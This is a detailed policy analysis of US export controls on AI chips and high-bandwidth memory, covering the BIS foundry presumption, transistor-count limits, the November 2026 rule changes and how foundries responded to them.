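The evidence is thinner than the number of articles suggests, because Tom's Hardware's *AI chip smugglers exploit trade control loophole to bring banned HBM* and the other November stories summarise The Information's investigation without confirming it independently. None of them gives a total for the memory recovered this way. The research firm TechInsights found older Samsung and SK Hynix HBM in several samples of Huawei's Ascend 910C, according to Bloomberg Government's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top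 AI Chips* (2025). Both memory makers say they stopped selling to Huawei after the 2020 controls, according to Particle.news' *Teardowns Find TSMC and Samsung Parts in Huawei AI Chips*. But a teardown can identify who made the memory without showing how it reached the processor, and Huawei had a much larger source of HBM than decoy packages.

That source was China's stockpile, which SemiAnalysis estimated at 13 million stacks, 11.4 million of them from Samsung, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*. Samsung shipped about 7 million of them in December 2024 alone, because BIS announced the control on 2 December but gave companies until the 31st to comply. An Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so that month's shipments were enough for about 875,000 processors.

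Epoch AI has tried to estimate the quantity of smuggled HBM from the monthly revenue that CoAsia and Faraday publish. It treats revenue above the normal level as sales of restricted HBM and divides it by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. The result for 2026 is enough memory for 80,000 Ascend 950DTs with four stacks each, or 320,000 stacks. Epoch calls the estimate highly speculative, and the extra revenue could have innocent causes. The estimate also depends on the assumed price. At $15 per gigabyte, a 24-gigabyte stack costs $360, less than a tenth of the Shenzhen price. The difference may be the smugglers' margin, but if the two companies charged more than Epoch assumes, the same revenue represents fewer stacks.

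BIS's main defence against decoys is still the "dominant function" condition from December 2024. The foundry presumption of January 2025 is little help, because it applies to packages with many transistors and a decoy has few. AI Frontiers urged BIS to issue red-flag guidance for exporters, which would be useful because a packaging company can see that a customer is attaching expensive memory to a processor that has no market.

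### Chinese supply in late 2026

The stockpile is nearly gone. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share during 2026 and to make about 1.5 million Ascend processors this year, from several kinds of memory:

| Memory | Processor | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-HBM, probably similar to LPDDR | 950PR | 750,000 |
| Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 910C | 430,000 |
| HBM made in China | 950DT | 240,000 |
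| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 950DT | 80,000 |

Half of these processors use no HBM, and only about one in six uses HBM made in China. Smuggled memory, including enough from 2025 for roughly 150,000 processors, accounts for about 15% of the total if Epoch's estimate is right.

ChangXin (CXMT) makes most of China's domestic HBM, and XMC makes roughly a tenth as much. Epoch uses SemiAnalysis's forecast that CXMT will increase its HBM wafer starts from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. Many of the resulting stacks do not work. HardverFokusz.hu puts CXMT's HBM3E yield at only 20% to 30% but gives no source. In January 2025 BIS widened the definition of advanced DRAM used in its equipment controls, so those controls affect more of the plants that could make HBM.

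*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) identified HBM as the bottleneck in Huawei's production. The Chinese government seems to agree, since it reportedly asked Washington to relax the HBM controls as part of a trade deal, according to TrendForce. The control has therefore worked reasonably well despite the leaks. Epoch calculates that even if Huawei smuggled ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, which it considers implausible, Huawei's computing output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

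### When the base die is advanced logic

The base die used to be a modest part of the stack. With HBM4, companies are starting to design their own base dies. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* describes plans to move memory controllers into the base die and to put computing circuits under the memory. According to Epoch, Nvidia says its custom base dies will provide 30% more bandwidth than standard HBM4E and free up 25% more area on the compute die. The rules don't make clear whether a non-planar base die counts as a "logic die" in the density calculation.

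The wording supports both answers to whether a base die counts as logic. In the HBM note, BIS uses the term "logic integrated circuit" for a die that serves as a control interface, and much of a base die's function is to control the interface to memory. But the same note distinguishes packages with "both HBM and logic" from HBM alone. If every base die were logic, every HBM stack would contain both, and the distinction would mean little.

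Nvidia's change makes it more important whether the base dies count. Suppose the designer of the two-die example moves enough circuits into the base dies to shrink each compute die from 200 to 160 square millimetres. The TPP is still 2,400. If the base dies do not count, the performance density rises from 6.0 to 7.5 and the package stays in paragraph a. If four base dies of 110 square millimetres count, the density is about 3.2 and the package falls under paragraph b.

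Counting the base dies has the opposite effect on the transistor total that foundries and packagers use. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) estimates the number of transistors on a die by multiplying its area by the number that the process can fit on a square millimetre, which is 90 million for the example die. A base die of 110 square millimetres on the same process would count as 9.9 billion transistors, even if connections to the memory took up much of its surface. One example die with two such stacks would then total about 38 billion transistors instead of 18 billion, which is above the 30-billion limit for packages with HBM. The higher limits that BIS set for later years apply only to packages without HBM.

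The most sensible reading depends on what the base die does. A standard base die that only tests the memory and passes signals along is part of a memory product, and its area does not reflect computing capability. Processing units in a base die add to TPP, so leaving out the silicon they occupy would distort the density. The case is less clear for a base die that contains only the memory controller. The controller used to take up space on the compute die, which favours counting its area, but the HBM note treats control interfaces as belonging with the memory.

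Computing circuits in the base die would also reopen the question of dominant function. A stack whose base die is only a controller stays in 3A090.c. If that die also contains a small processor, the exporter can argue that the stack is now a co-packaged processor, and there would be no second die to discard and nothing to desolder.

Until BIS rules on base dies, a cautious exporter would count their transistors but not their area, since each choice gives the stricter result. If a memory company orders a base die from a foundry and the die is an advanced logic circuit, the foundry must presume that it is a controlled AI chip even before anyone has put memory on it.

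## How foundries and packagers must judge a die before it is packaged

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend 910B, one of Huawei's AI processors, and found a compute die made by TSMC. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei four years earlier because of US controls. BIS responded with the foundry presumption, which requires foundries and packaging companies to treat every advanced logic die as a controlled AI chip until someone BIS trusts vouches for it.

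### Sophgo, TSMC and Huawei

TechInsights told TSMC what it had found, and TSMC informed the US Commerce Department. The die matched a design TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer with ties to Bitmain, which makes machines for mining cryptocurrency. Reuters reported on 26 October 2024 that TSMC had stopped shipping to Sophgo.

All three companies denied breaking the rules. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. Huawei said it had not produced chips through TSMC since the 2020 controls took effect. Sophgo said it had never done business with Huawei, directly or indirectly, and sent TSMC an investigation report to support this. TSMC's statement fits the evidence if it means TSMC never knowingly supplied Huawei. Sophgo's is harder to accept, because dies of its design reached Huawei in very large numbers.

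CSIS put the number at more than 2 million dies, SemiAnalysis at 2.9 million, and Lennart Heim of the research institute RAND at nearly 3 million. The newer Ascend 910C uses two of these dies, so 2.9 million would be enough for about 1.45 million processors. China's stockpile of 13 million HBM stacks would be enough for a similar number, 1.6 million, at eight stacks each. The two estimates are consistent, although SemiAnalysis made both. In 2025 TechInsights was still finding TSMC dies in samples of the 910C, as one would expect if Huawei was working through a stockpile.

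In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips made at 7 nanometres or below to Chinese customers, according to Reuters. In January 2025 BIS added Sophgo to the Entity List in a rule that named 16 entities, 14 of them in China and two in Singapore.

Reuters reported in April 2025, citing two people familiar with an investigation into the affair, that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle it. BIS had not imposed that penalty, and TSMC said it was cooperating. The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, which would be about $1 billion based on SemiAnalysis's estimate that the wafers were worth about $500 million.

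### A warning level set too high

In October 2023, BIS told foundries to treat an order as a "red flag" if the product would contain more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory. A red flag is a sign of possible evasion that an exporter has to investigate before shipping. A foundry that could not resolve its doubts was supposed to ask BIS for an opinion or apply for a licence.

In the preamble to its January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could meet the thresholds in 3A090, and that foundries had no guidance for those chips. A die with the example's performance density of 6.0 reaches the lowest TPP threshold of 1,600 at 267 square millimetres. On the same process, with 90 million transistors per square millimetre, it would have about 24 billion transistors, less than half the warning level of 50 billion.

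The preamble describes a die that becomes controlled only when an OSAT packages it. In that example, the customer orders a die just under the warning level. With the example process, a die of 49 billion transistors would measure 544 square millimetres and have a TPP of about 3,270. It would already fall under 3A090.a.2, and two of them in a package would have a combined TPP of about 6,530. The preamble's scheme therefore works best with dies much smaller or much slower than BIS's example.

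A foundry that both makes and packages the chip may not know much more. Its contract may forbid it to analyse the customer's design file, and even with the file, a chip's speed is hard to work out. So BIS wanted a test based on facts that manufacturers can check. A foundry always knows which process it used, and a foundry and an OSAT can together establish the number of transistors.

### The presumption and the three ways to overcome it

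The presumption covers logic dies made at the "16/14 nanometer node" or below, or with non-planar transistors. A foundry or an OSAT that wants to export or reexport such a die, or transfer it within a country, must presume that the die falls under 3A090.a and that it was designed or marketed for data centres. The data-centre presumption removes the exclusion that phone and desktop chips with a TPP below 4,800 would otherwise have.

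BIS published the rule on 16 January 2025 and gave companies until 31 January to comply. The rule offered three ways to overcome the presumption:

| Route | Who vouches for the chip | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Designer | A designer that BIS has approved or that counts as authorised | TPP and performance density are outside 3A090.a |
| Foundry | The foundry, if it packages the die itself outside Macau and the D:5 countries | The final package has fewer transistors than the limit |
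| OSAT | An OSAT on the approved list, if it packages the die | The final package has fewer transistors than the limit |

The designer route can apply to a die on its own. The Bureau of Industry and Security asks for a datasheet or other statement about "the IC", and does not mention the final package. If a die has a TPP of 1,200, Nvidia could truthfully say so even if it planned to put two in each package. But the OSAT faces the presumption again when it ships the finished package. Nvidia would then have to give the package's TPP of 2,400, and the package would need a licence wherever 3A090.a requires one.

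On the foundry and OSAT routes, the transistor count covers the final package. If TSMC ships example dies to an approved OSAT in South Korea, the OSAT must state before packaging them how many transistors the package will contain. If the customer later asks for two dies in each package instead of one, the OSAT can no longer give that statement for the finished product. If the OSAT forwards the loose dies to another packaging plant, it must overcome the presumption for that shipment too. The weak point is still a customer that exports the loose dies itself, because the presumption does not bind that customer.

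The rule does not define "designer", although BIS added five other definitions. The meaning is usually obvious for a single die. But if an unknown start-up buys compute dies from AMD and combines them with its own input/output die, AMD can vouch for its dies, while the start-up arguably designed the package. The safest reading is that the OSAT must then either get a statement from an approved or authorised designer of the whole package or count transistors.

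### Who is on the lists

BIS initially approved 33 designers. Most are American, and many, including Boeing, Honeywell and the payments company Block, are not mainly chip companies. MediaTek and Realtek are the only Taiwanese companies. A designer whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or a D:5 country cannot be approved, because BIS expects such companies to come under pressure to give foundries false information.

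The list of 24 approved OSATs includes ASE and Amkor as well as foundries that package chips, such as TSMC and Samsung. China's JCET is not on the list and is not eligible. Several of the 24, including Ardentec of Taiwan and Doosan Tesna of South Korea, mainly test chips. Their approval is of limited use because the OSAT route requires the approved company to package the die.

Many legitimate designers were on neither list, so BIS created a temporary category of authorised designers. Until 13 April 2026, this category covered any designer headquartered in Taiwan or in one of the allied countries in Groups A:1 and A:5, provided the designer had no parent in Macau or a D:5 country and gave the foundry certain information about itself. The foundry had to report this information to BIS every quarter, along with the products and quantities it sold.

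The foundry also had to fill in a vetting form with 21 questions about the designer, such as whether it lacks a website, whether its telephone code matches its address and whether it is paying more than the market price. These questions are good for exposing shell companies but would have been less useful against Sophgo, a real business with real products. Sophgo could not have become an authorised designer anyway because it is Chinese.

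After 13 April 2026, a designer counts as authorised only if it applied for approval within the past 180 days. These terms disadvantage companies that applied early. A Taiwanese designer that applied in March 2025 and was still waiting would have lost its status as soon as the new terms began, while a competitor that applied on 13 April 2026 would have kept it until 10 October. A designer still authorised when the November 2026 rule took effect must have applied in late May or later.

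A Taiwanese or South Korean designer that loses authorised status can still use a foundry. The foundry or an approved OSAT can package its chip if the chip is small enough. A start-up with a large AI processor has a more serious problem, because its own performance figures count only with BIS's approval.

### Counting the transistors

The foundry or OSAT adds up the estimated transistor counts (area times process density) for all the advanced logic dies in the final package. The total must be below 30 billion. For packages without HBM, the limit rises to 35 billion for shipments in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

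At 200 square millimetres and 90 million transistors per square millimetre, one example die counts as 18 billion transistors, so a package with one die passes. A package with two counts as 36 billion and fails. Without HBM, the two-die package would still fail in 2027 but would pass from 2029. Input/output and cache dies also count if they are made on an advanced process. Adding a 140-square-millimetre input/output die on the same process to a single compute die raises the total to 30.6 billion transistors but adds nothing to TPP.

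The same limit allows very different amounts of silicon on different processes. The densities in this table are rounded assumptions based on figures commonly quoted for TSMC.

| Process | Transistors per mm² (millions) | Area that reaches 30 billion (mm²) | Count for the largest ordinary die, 858 mm² (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 29 | 1,034 | 25 |
| 7 nm | 90 | 333 | 77 |
| 5 nm | 140 | 214 | 120 |
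| 3 nm | 220 | 136 | 189 |

An ordinary single-die chip made at 16 nanometres cannot reach the limit, but at 3 nanometres a die smaller than the example die can.

### How far the estimate is off

Real dies hold fewer transistors than the process allows. Designers leave room for wiring, use larger transistors where they need speed, and give part of the area to circuits that drive signals out of the chip. The technical note by the Bureau of Industry and Security concedes that the estimate "may be significantly higher than the true transistor count". With the assumed densities, the excess for four published designs is between about a quarter and two-fifths:

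| Processor | Area (mm²) | Estimate (billions) | Published count (billions) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (7 nm) | 826 | 74 | 54 | 37% |
| Biren BR100 (7 nm) | 1,074 | 97 | 77 | 26% |
| Nvidia H100 (5 nm class) | 814 | 114 | 80 | 42% |
| Xiaomi XRING O1, a phone chip (3 nm) | 109 | 24 | 19 | 26% |

Overestimating is safe for BIS because a die that passes on the estimate will also pass on the real count. For borderline cases, the note lets the foundry or OSAT count the transistors in the layout file with standard design software, which can change the result. At the A100's real density, the example die would hold about 13 billion transistors, so a package with two would contain 26 billion and pass, even though it fails on the area estimate.

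BIS itself says that a contract may forbid the foundry to analyse the layout file. An OSAT may never receive the file. A designer who wants the more favourable count therefore has to let the manufacturer examine the design. This is reasonable to ask of an honest company, though perhaps not if the OSAT also works for its competitors.

BIS defines the density of a process as the number of transistors that "can be fabricated" per square millimetre, but that number depends on the kind of circuit, which BIS does not specify. Published figures usually describe a standard mix of logic, while cache memory is packed more tightly. TSMC's smallest 7-nanometre memory cell fits six transistors into 0.027 square micrometres, or 222 million transistors per square millimetre. At that density, the example die would count as having 44 billion transistors. BIS surely meant the ordinary logic figure, but foundries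 may not all use the same mix, so two OSATs could get different totals for the same package.

### Controlled chips that pass the count

Passing the transistor count only removes the presumption. TPP and performance density still determine the chip's classification, and a chip with fewer than 30 billion transistors can fall under 3A090.a. On the example process, this happens to data-centre chips between 267 and 333 square millimetres, which have 24 to 30 billion transistors, a TPP of 1,600 to 2,000 and a performance density of 6.0.

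Newer designs get more computing out of each transistor, which widens the gap. A quarter of an H100 would fall well within 3A090.a.2. It would have about 20 billion transistors, or about 28 billion when estimated from its area, so TSMC could truthfully attest that it was below the transistor limit. TSMC would then be relying again on the customer's account of the chip's performance, which BIS had decided not to trust.

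BIS judged it "very unlikely" that a package under the transistor limit would be an advanced AI chip. That is true of most chips of this size, which go into phones, cars and network equipment, but less true of a chip designed to fit under the limit. Eight packages with a TPP of 2,000 each have about the same arithmetic performance as one H100, though the links between them would be much slower. The limit is better at stopping large processors than many small ones, and the planned increase to 40 billion transistors would weaken it further unless phone chips grow at the same rate.

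It would have stopped a repeat of the Sophgo order, though. A 7-nanometre die with roughly the A100's performance would have to be very unusual to be smaller than 333 square millimetres, so TSMC would have needed a licence for it whatever Sophgo said about the design.

### Faults in the text

Paragraph d, the last paragraph of the note that contains the presumption, seems to say the opposite of what BIS intended. According to the preamble, a foundry must presume that a die is controlled if its package will have a transistor count "exceeding" the limit. Paragraph d instead applies the presumption to a package whose count "is below 30 billion transistors". On a literal reading, a foundry that attests to 18 billion transistors triggers the presumption under paragraph d, even though the same attestation overcomes it under another paragraph.

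A literal reading of paragraph d makes little sense. The opening of the note already presumes that all advanced logic dies are controlled, whatever their transistor count, and the foundry and OSAT routes would have no purpose if a low count restored that presumption. BIS probably copied the wording of those routes into paragraph d without reversing it. Still, violations carry heavy fines, so company lawyers would rather not rely on BIS to disregard the literal wording.

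The higher limits for packages without HBM also skip a year:

| Year of shipment | Limit with HBM (billions) | Limit without HBM, as written (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 30 | 30 |
| 2027 | 30 | 35 |
| 2028 | 30 | 30 |
| 2029 and later | 30 | 40 |

A package with 33 billion transistors and no HBM could pass in December 2027, fail in January 2028 and pass again a year later. BIS may have meant the 35-billion limit to last through 2028. But the preamble has the same gap for 2028, so a company cannot cite it to show that BIS meant something other than what the rule says, as it can with paragraph d. A cautious foundry would plan on a 30-billion limit for 2028.

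The drafting also contains smaller errors. The note cites "supplement no. 6 to this part" for the list of approved designers, but the note is in part 774 and the list is in part 740. One sentence in the preamble suggests that processing by an approved OSAT is enough to overcome the presumption, but the rule also requires the OSAT to attest to the count.

In February 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security published a correction that reprinted the whole note but changed only the table of licence requirements. The table had mistakenly applied the controls to everything in the entry "except 3A090.a" instead of to 3A090.a. The correction left paragraph d unchanged and did not add the missing year.

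### Objections to the rule and BIS's reasons

The most persuasive complaint is that the presumption covers manufacturing processes about a decade old. Nvidia's 2017 V100, made at 12 nanometres, has an 815-square-millimetre die, close to the reticle limit. Its TPP is 2,000 and its performance density is about 2.5, so it falls outside 3A090 entirely. If a die that large is uncontrolled, it seems excessive to presume that a 16-nanometre television chip is an AI processor.

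Chiplets are the best answer to this objection. Two V100 dies in one package would have a TPP of 4,000 and fall under 3A090.b, and three would have a TPP of 6,000 and fall under 3A090.a. An old process limits the performance of each die, but a package can combine several, and the foundry that makes the dies may not see the package. This justifies checking how many dies go into the package, as the foundry and OSAT routes did. It is a weaker reason to require a licence when an approved company has confirmed that the package contains only one die.

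The rule also favours companies already known to BIS. Applicants for either list must disclose their ownership and planned products and accept on-site reviews by American officials. Several government departments then consider the application. An established designer can manage this, but a start-up may have to wait for approval before it can order its first chip. Customers of an unlisted OSAT have a reason to move elsewhere. In early 2025, TrendForce relayed reports that TSMC was withholding chips made at 16 nanometres or below from Chinese customers who had not arranged packaging with an approved company.

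The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered that companies had asked for clear rules, and that many had said they did not know how thoroughly to check a customer's claims. It presented the process and the transistor count as "objective, bright-line rules". It put the reporting duty on foundries because only a few can make such chips, whereas designers and OSATs are numerous. BIS estimated that there would be 375 more licence applications a year and 1,704 other submissions, with the latter taking 385 hours in all, or about 14 minutes each. That seems optimistic given the 21-question background check, although a foundry could reuse much of its work from one quarter to the next.

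### The November 2026 change

Until November 2026, a Chinese designer could have an advanced chip made in Taiwan or South Korea without a licence, as long as the foundry or an approved OSAT packaged it and confirmed that its transistor count was low. The Bureau of Industry and Security no longer allows this for designers in places where advanced AI chips need a licence.

이 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, a South Korean trade newspaper article, that some designers have lost the foundry and OSAT routes and can use only the designer route. These are designers located in a country in Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or in one of the five countries, such as Singapore, that the same rule added to the licence requirement. Designers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in any of these countries are also affected. Morrison Foerster add that the change applies to designers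 that are neither approved nor authorised, so companies such as Nvidia and MediaTek can carry on as before.

Combined with the conditions for approved and authorised status in the January 2025 rule, this gives the following result:

| Designer | Can its own performance figures count? | Can a low transistor count help? |
|---|---|---|
| Approved company, such as MediaTek | Yes | Yes |
| Taiwanese or South Korean company, not approved | For 180 days after it applies for approval | Yes |
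| Singaporean company, not approved | Only once BIS approves it | No |
| Chinese company, or a foreign subsidiary of one | No | No |

A Chinese designer cannot use the one remaining route either, because it can be neither approved nor authorised, so it needs a licence or an exception. A Singaporean designer can apply for approval but cannot use the temporary status in the meantime.

The rule is less clear for an American or European company with a design office in Malaysia or China. The parent's headquarters would not cause a problem, but the office's location might, unless the parent is on the approved list and the listing covers the whole group. Israel is in Group D:4 and has many chip designers, but they are probably not affected, because BIS has generally excluded Israel from the licence requirement for these chips and its summary of the new rule refers to destinations that "face a license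 requirement".

The stated purpose is to stop Chinese investors from setting up front companies in Southeast Asia and splitting a design so that each chip stays below the limit. The count could not catch this, because each package really is small. The designer's origin is a cruder test, but it does not depend on the chip's design, so evading it would require hiding who owns the company rather than redesigning the chip.

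BIS has explained this part of the rule only briefly. In its press release, BIS (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, and discusses remote access to data centres but does not mention foundries. Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, but the rule already applies.

### What the foundries did

TSMC told its staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer obtains an American licence, according to two people quoted in a Reuters report, *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (The Straits Times, 2026). The guidance generally limits affected Chinese designers to TSMC's 28- and 40-nanometre processes, and only for chips that use neither HBM nor advanced packaging. TSMC said only that it would comply with the rules and did not comment on rumours.

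If the two people are right, TSMC is going further than the presumption requires. The presumption does not cover its 28- and 40-nanometre processes, because they use planar transistors. But a planar compute die still adds to a package's TPP, and a customer could use advanced packaging to join many such dies. By refusing to combine old processes with new packaging, TSMC avoids having to work out what the finished package can do.

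The Straits Times also reports that TSMC is looking more closely at customers' parent companies, large shareholders, packaging firms and shipping routes. The checks extend to orders from subsidiaries and intermediaries in Taiwan, the United States, Europe and Japan. In checking large shareholders, TSMC is looking beyond the ultimate parent named in the rule, perhaps because it learned from the Sophgo case that a plausible customer can pass chips on to someone else.

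Samsung paused some shipments too, according to the *Financial Times*. TSMC also put some non-Chinese designers on hold while it checked their orders, according to *Nikkei Asia*. *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China* (Faisal, 2026) relays both reports. Some of the orders may resume once the foundries finish their checks or BIS grants licences.

The pauses affect far more than AI chips. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, mentions chips for phones, televisions and cars. Faisal writes that the new rule abolished an exemption for chips with non-AI uses such as smartphones. The January 2025 rule had no explicit exemption for such uses, but its transistor limit had a similar effect because most phone chips have few enough transistors to pass.

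TSMC makes Xiaomi's XRING O1, a phone chip, at 3 nanometres. The chip's AI unit performs 44 trillion operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 350 if these are 8-bit operations, far below every threshold in 3A090. With an estimated 24 billion transistors, the chip could pass the transistor-count test in the January 2025 rule. But because Xiaomi is Chinese, TSMC has had to presume since November that the chip is a data-centre AI processor, and neither a datasheet from Xiaomi nor a transistor count can rebut that presumption.

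The stricter rule also stops real AI chips. A source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process until 19 November, although Reuters could not verify how those chips were made. If they used the transistor count, each package could have had a TPP of about 2,000 at the example die's density. Those designers must now get a licence or turn to SMIC, and so must Chinese makers of phone and car chips that need an advanced process.

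In South Korea, the loss falls on companies that BIS trusts. Six of the 24 approved OSATs are South Korean: Samsung, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon and Steco. According to 이, small and medium-sized designers without approved status were the main users of the packaging routes, which gave South Korean foundries and packaging companies a way to fill orders quickly. An approved OSAT can still vouch for a chip from a designer in Seoul or Taipei, but it can no longer vouch for one from Singapore or Shanghai, even if it packaged the chip itself and knows exactly which dies are inside.

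## Following a die across borders and proving what a package contains

The foundry presumption has no effect unless US law applies to the die, and most advanced dies come from Taiwan or South Korea. The EAR cover everything inside the United States and American-made goods anywhere. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (Part 734 of the regulations) extends the EAR to many foreign goods, mainly because of the American technology used to make them or the American content inside them.

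### The foreign direct product rule

The version of this rule for advanced computing, § 734.9(h), covers foreign products that come directly from listed American technology or software. It also covers products from a plant with an essential machine that is itself the direct product of such technology or software, and testing machines can count as essential. In both cases, the rule applies only if the product is in ECCN 3A090, 4A090 or a related ".z" entry, but it applies wherever the product is going.

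Under § 734.9(h), a product's classification helps determine whether the EAR apply at all, not just whether the product needs a licence. The example die has a TPP of 1,200, which is too low for 3A090, so the rule does not cover it. A trading company that buys such dies loose in Taiwan might therefore be able to ship them to a Chinese packaging plant without regard to American law.

A foundry or an OSAT shipping the same dies would face the presumption. Other versions of the rule have no performance threshold. They cover chips for supercomputers in China, or for Huawei and certain other Entity List companies, but apply only if the shipper knows about the buyer or the use.

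### A package with dies from two foundries

Suppose a packaging company joins two dies. One comes from a foundry that uses American machines, and the other from a foundry that claims to use none. The package has a TPP of 2,400 and falls under 3A090.a.2, so the remaining question is whether American technology helped produce it.

The second foundry's claim will rarely decide whether American controls cover the package, because the packaging plant also helps to produce it. In a note to a related rule on chipmaking equipment, BIS counts assembly, testing and packaging as part of producing an integrated circuit. If the same reading applies here, one essential American testing machine in the packaging plant is enough. Design software could be enough too, since most designers of advanced chips use American programs.

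The rule is hardest to apply when the packaging plant also avoids American technology, leaving the first die as the only American link. The equipment rules cover a machine simply because it contains a chip from a plant that uses American technology, but § 734.9(h) has no such clause. BIS could argue that the first foundry produced part of the package, since the agency's note also counts wafer fabrication as production. The packaging company could reply that BIS used "contains" in the equipment rules but not here. The company's reading fits the text better, but relying on it would be a large risk.

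An exporter would need evidence from the designer, both foundries and the packaging plant to show that the rule did not apply. BIS publishes a model certificate in which a supplier states that its product would be subject to the EAR if it went to certain buyers or destinations. The certificate is voluntary, and BIS does not treat it as a substitute for the exporter's own checks.

### The de minimis rule

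A foreign product also comes under the EAR if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value. The limit is 10% for a few destinations, including Iran and North Korea. Content is "controlled" if it would need a licence when shipped to the same destination by itself.

A die made in Taiwan is not American content, even if an American company designed it. If one of the example dies were made in Arizona, it would usually still not count for a shipment to China, because a die with a TPP of 1,200 can generally go there without a licence.

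Suppose the Arizona die is powerful enough to fall under 3A090 by itself. It is worth $1,000 in a package worth $3,000, so the American share is 33%. If the packaging company adds four South Korean memory stacks at $360 each, the package is worth $4,440 and the American share drops to 22.5%, which is below the limit, even though the extra memory makes the processor more useful.

This would rarely free an AI processor from American control, since the foreign direct product rule usually covers it anyway. According to Morrison Foerster, the data-centre control of November 2026 also stops companies from relying on the de minimis rule for the chips it covers if they know that an American-made chip is going to a use the control prohibits.

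### From a wafer in Taiwan to a data centre in Japan

An American designer on the BIS approved list orders enough example dies for 6,000 two-die packages. At 300 dies per wafer and a yield of 82%, it needs 49 wafers, which fit into two standard shipping boxes. The foundry in Taiwan sends the wafers to an OSAT in Malaysia, which packages the dies and ships them to a server maker in Thailand. The servers then go to a data centre in Japan. All four companies are private, and none has a Chinese parent.

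| Stage | Item | Who ships or transfers it | What that company can know | Position since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan to Malaysia | 49 wafers; each die is outside 3A090 | Foundry | Process, die area, designer's performance figures | No licence, because an approved designer vouches for the die |
| Malaysia to Thailand | 6,000 packages under 3A090.a.2 | OSAT | Number of dies in each package, test results, server maker's identity | Licence or a manufacturing exception |
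| Thailand to Japan | 750 servers under 4A090 | Server maker | Parts list, datasheets, buyer's identity | No licence for Japan as a destination |
| Inside the data centre | Installed servers | Operator | Who rents the computing power, and how much | Licence if Chinese-owned customers get more than 12,000,000 TPP |

The whole order has a TPP of 14,400,000, and it leaves Taiwan as two boxes of wafers that need no licence.

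The first shipment would be different for a Taiwanese designer with neither BIS approval nor temporary authorised status. The OSAT could not overcome the presumption with a transistor count, because two dies count as 36 billion transistors. The foundry would have to treat the wafers as 3A090.a and get a licence or use an exception to send them to Malaysia, one of the five countries that BIS added in November. If an American company owned the Malaysian plant, the exclusion for American-owned recipients could apply instead, though Morrison Foerster note that the shipper would have to report the transaction.

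The last stage can change after delivery. If the operator starts with Japanese customers and later wants to rent the entire system to a Chinese company, it needs a licence first, even if it took no part in the original export. It could rent out 5,000 of the 6,000 packages without a licence, because their combined TPP is exactly 12,000,000 and the control applies only above that limit. The server maker needs a licence to ship if it knows in advance that the operator plans to exceed that limit. Data centres that were already above it when the rule appeared have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

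### The manufacturing exception

License Exception Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM) lets companies move controlled chips between factories without applying for a licence each time. BIS created it in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. It was one of the few parts of that rule to survive its repeal in November 2026.

Oracle's *New BIS License Type C74*, a guide for users of its trade software, describes license exception ACM as covering shipments to a "private sector end user" outside Macau and the D:5 countries. The exception covers processors, servers, and related software and technology. The recipient must need the items for development, production, or another purpose listed in *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, by the trade law firm ST&R.

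In the example, ACM could cover the packages going to Thailand, because the server maker uses them to produce servers. It would not cover finished servers going to a data centre in Indonesia, since running a data centre is not manufacturing. Those servers would need a licence unless another exception applied.

A Chinese-owned packaging plant in Singapore is a harder case. Oracle's summary covers only the recipient's location, but BIS (2026) noted in its May guidance that the separate licence requirement for companies with a parent in a D:5 country still applies unless a listed exception is available. A shipper should therefore check that ACM allows for the recipient's owner as well as its location.

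### Knowledge and red flags

BIS can impose a civil fine on an exporter for shipping a controlled chip to China without a licence, even if the exporter believed the chip was uncontrolled. The exporter's knowledge does matter for controls that depend on the buyer or the use, including the data-centre control and the supercomputer rule.

Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and BIS can infer this awareness if a company deliberately ignored or avoided the facts. Refusing to open an email about the final customer therefore does not protect an exporter. A buyer's refusal to explain what a product is for is a typical red flag.

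The supplier of a single chiplet may neither know of a prohibited use nor see any red flags. Suppose a distributor orders 10,000 example dies and says they are for network equipment. The die suits that use, the price is normal, and the distributor has bought similar parts before. The supplier may never learn that a packaging company later put four of the dies into each AI processor.

A die's design provides some evidence of how it will be used. A supplier that builds in a fast link for connecting identical dies knows that customers will probably combine them. But the link does not show whether a particular customer will use two dies or four, or where the package will go. Asking for the package design would be a sensible precaution, though a small supplier may have trouble getting it from a large customer.

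The foundry presumption avoids this problem for foundries and OSATs. For others, BIS can remove the doubt with an individual notice, like the one it sent Nvidia about the H20. Such a notice can also declare a foreign-made product subject to the EAR. But BIS first has to find out about the transaction.

### Datasheets and customs codes

A datasheet is the quickest way to learn what a package contains. It may list the number of dies, the memory and the peak speed, which is enough to calculate TPP in a few minutes. But the seller writes it, so it is weak evidence if the seller is dishonest.

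Customs declarations cover far more shipments but in much less detail. Under the international customs system, monolithic and multichip circuits share heading 8542, and subheading 8542.31 covers all processors and controllers. A washing-machine controller and AMD's MI300X can have the same six-digit code. The subheading also covers processors combined with memory, so a smuggler could declare a decoy package containing expensive HBM as a processor without using an obviously false code.

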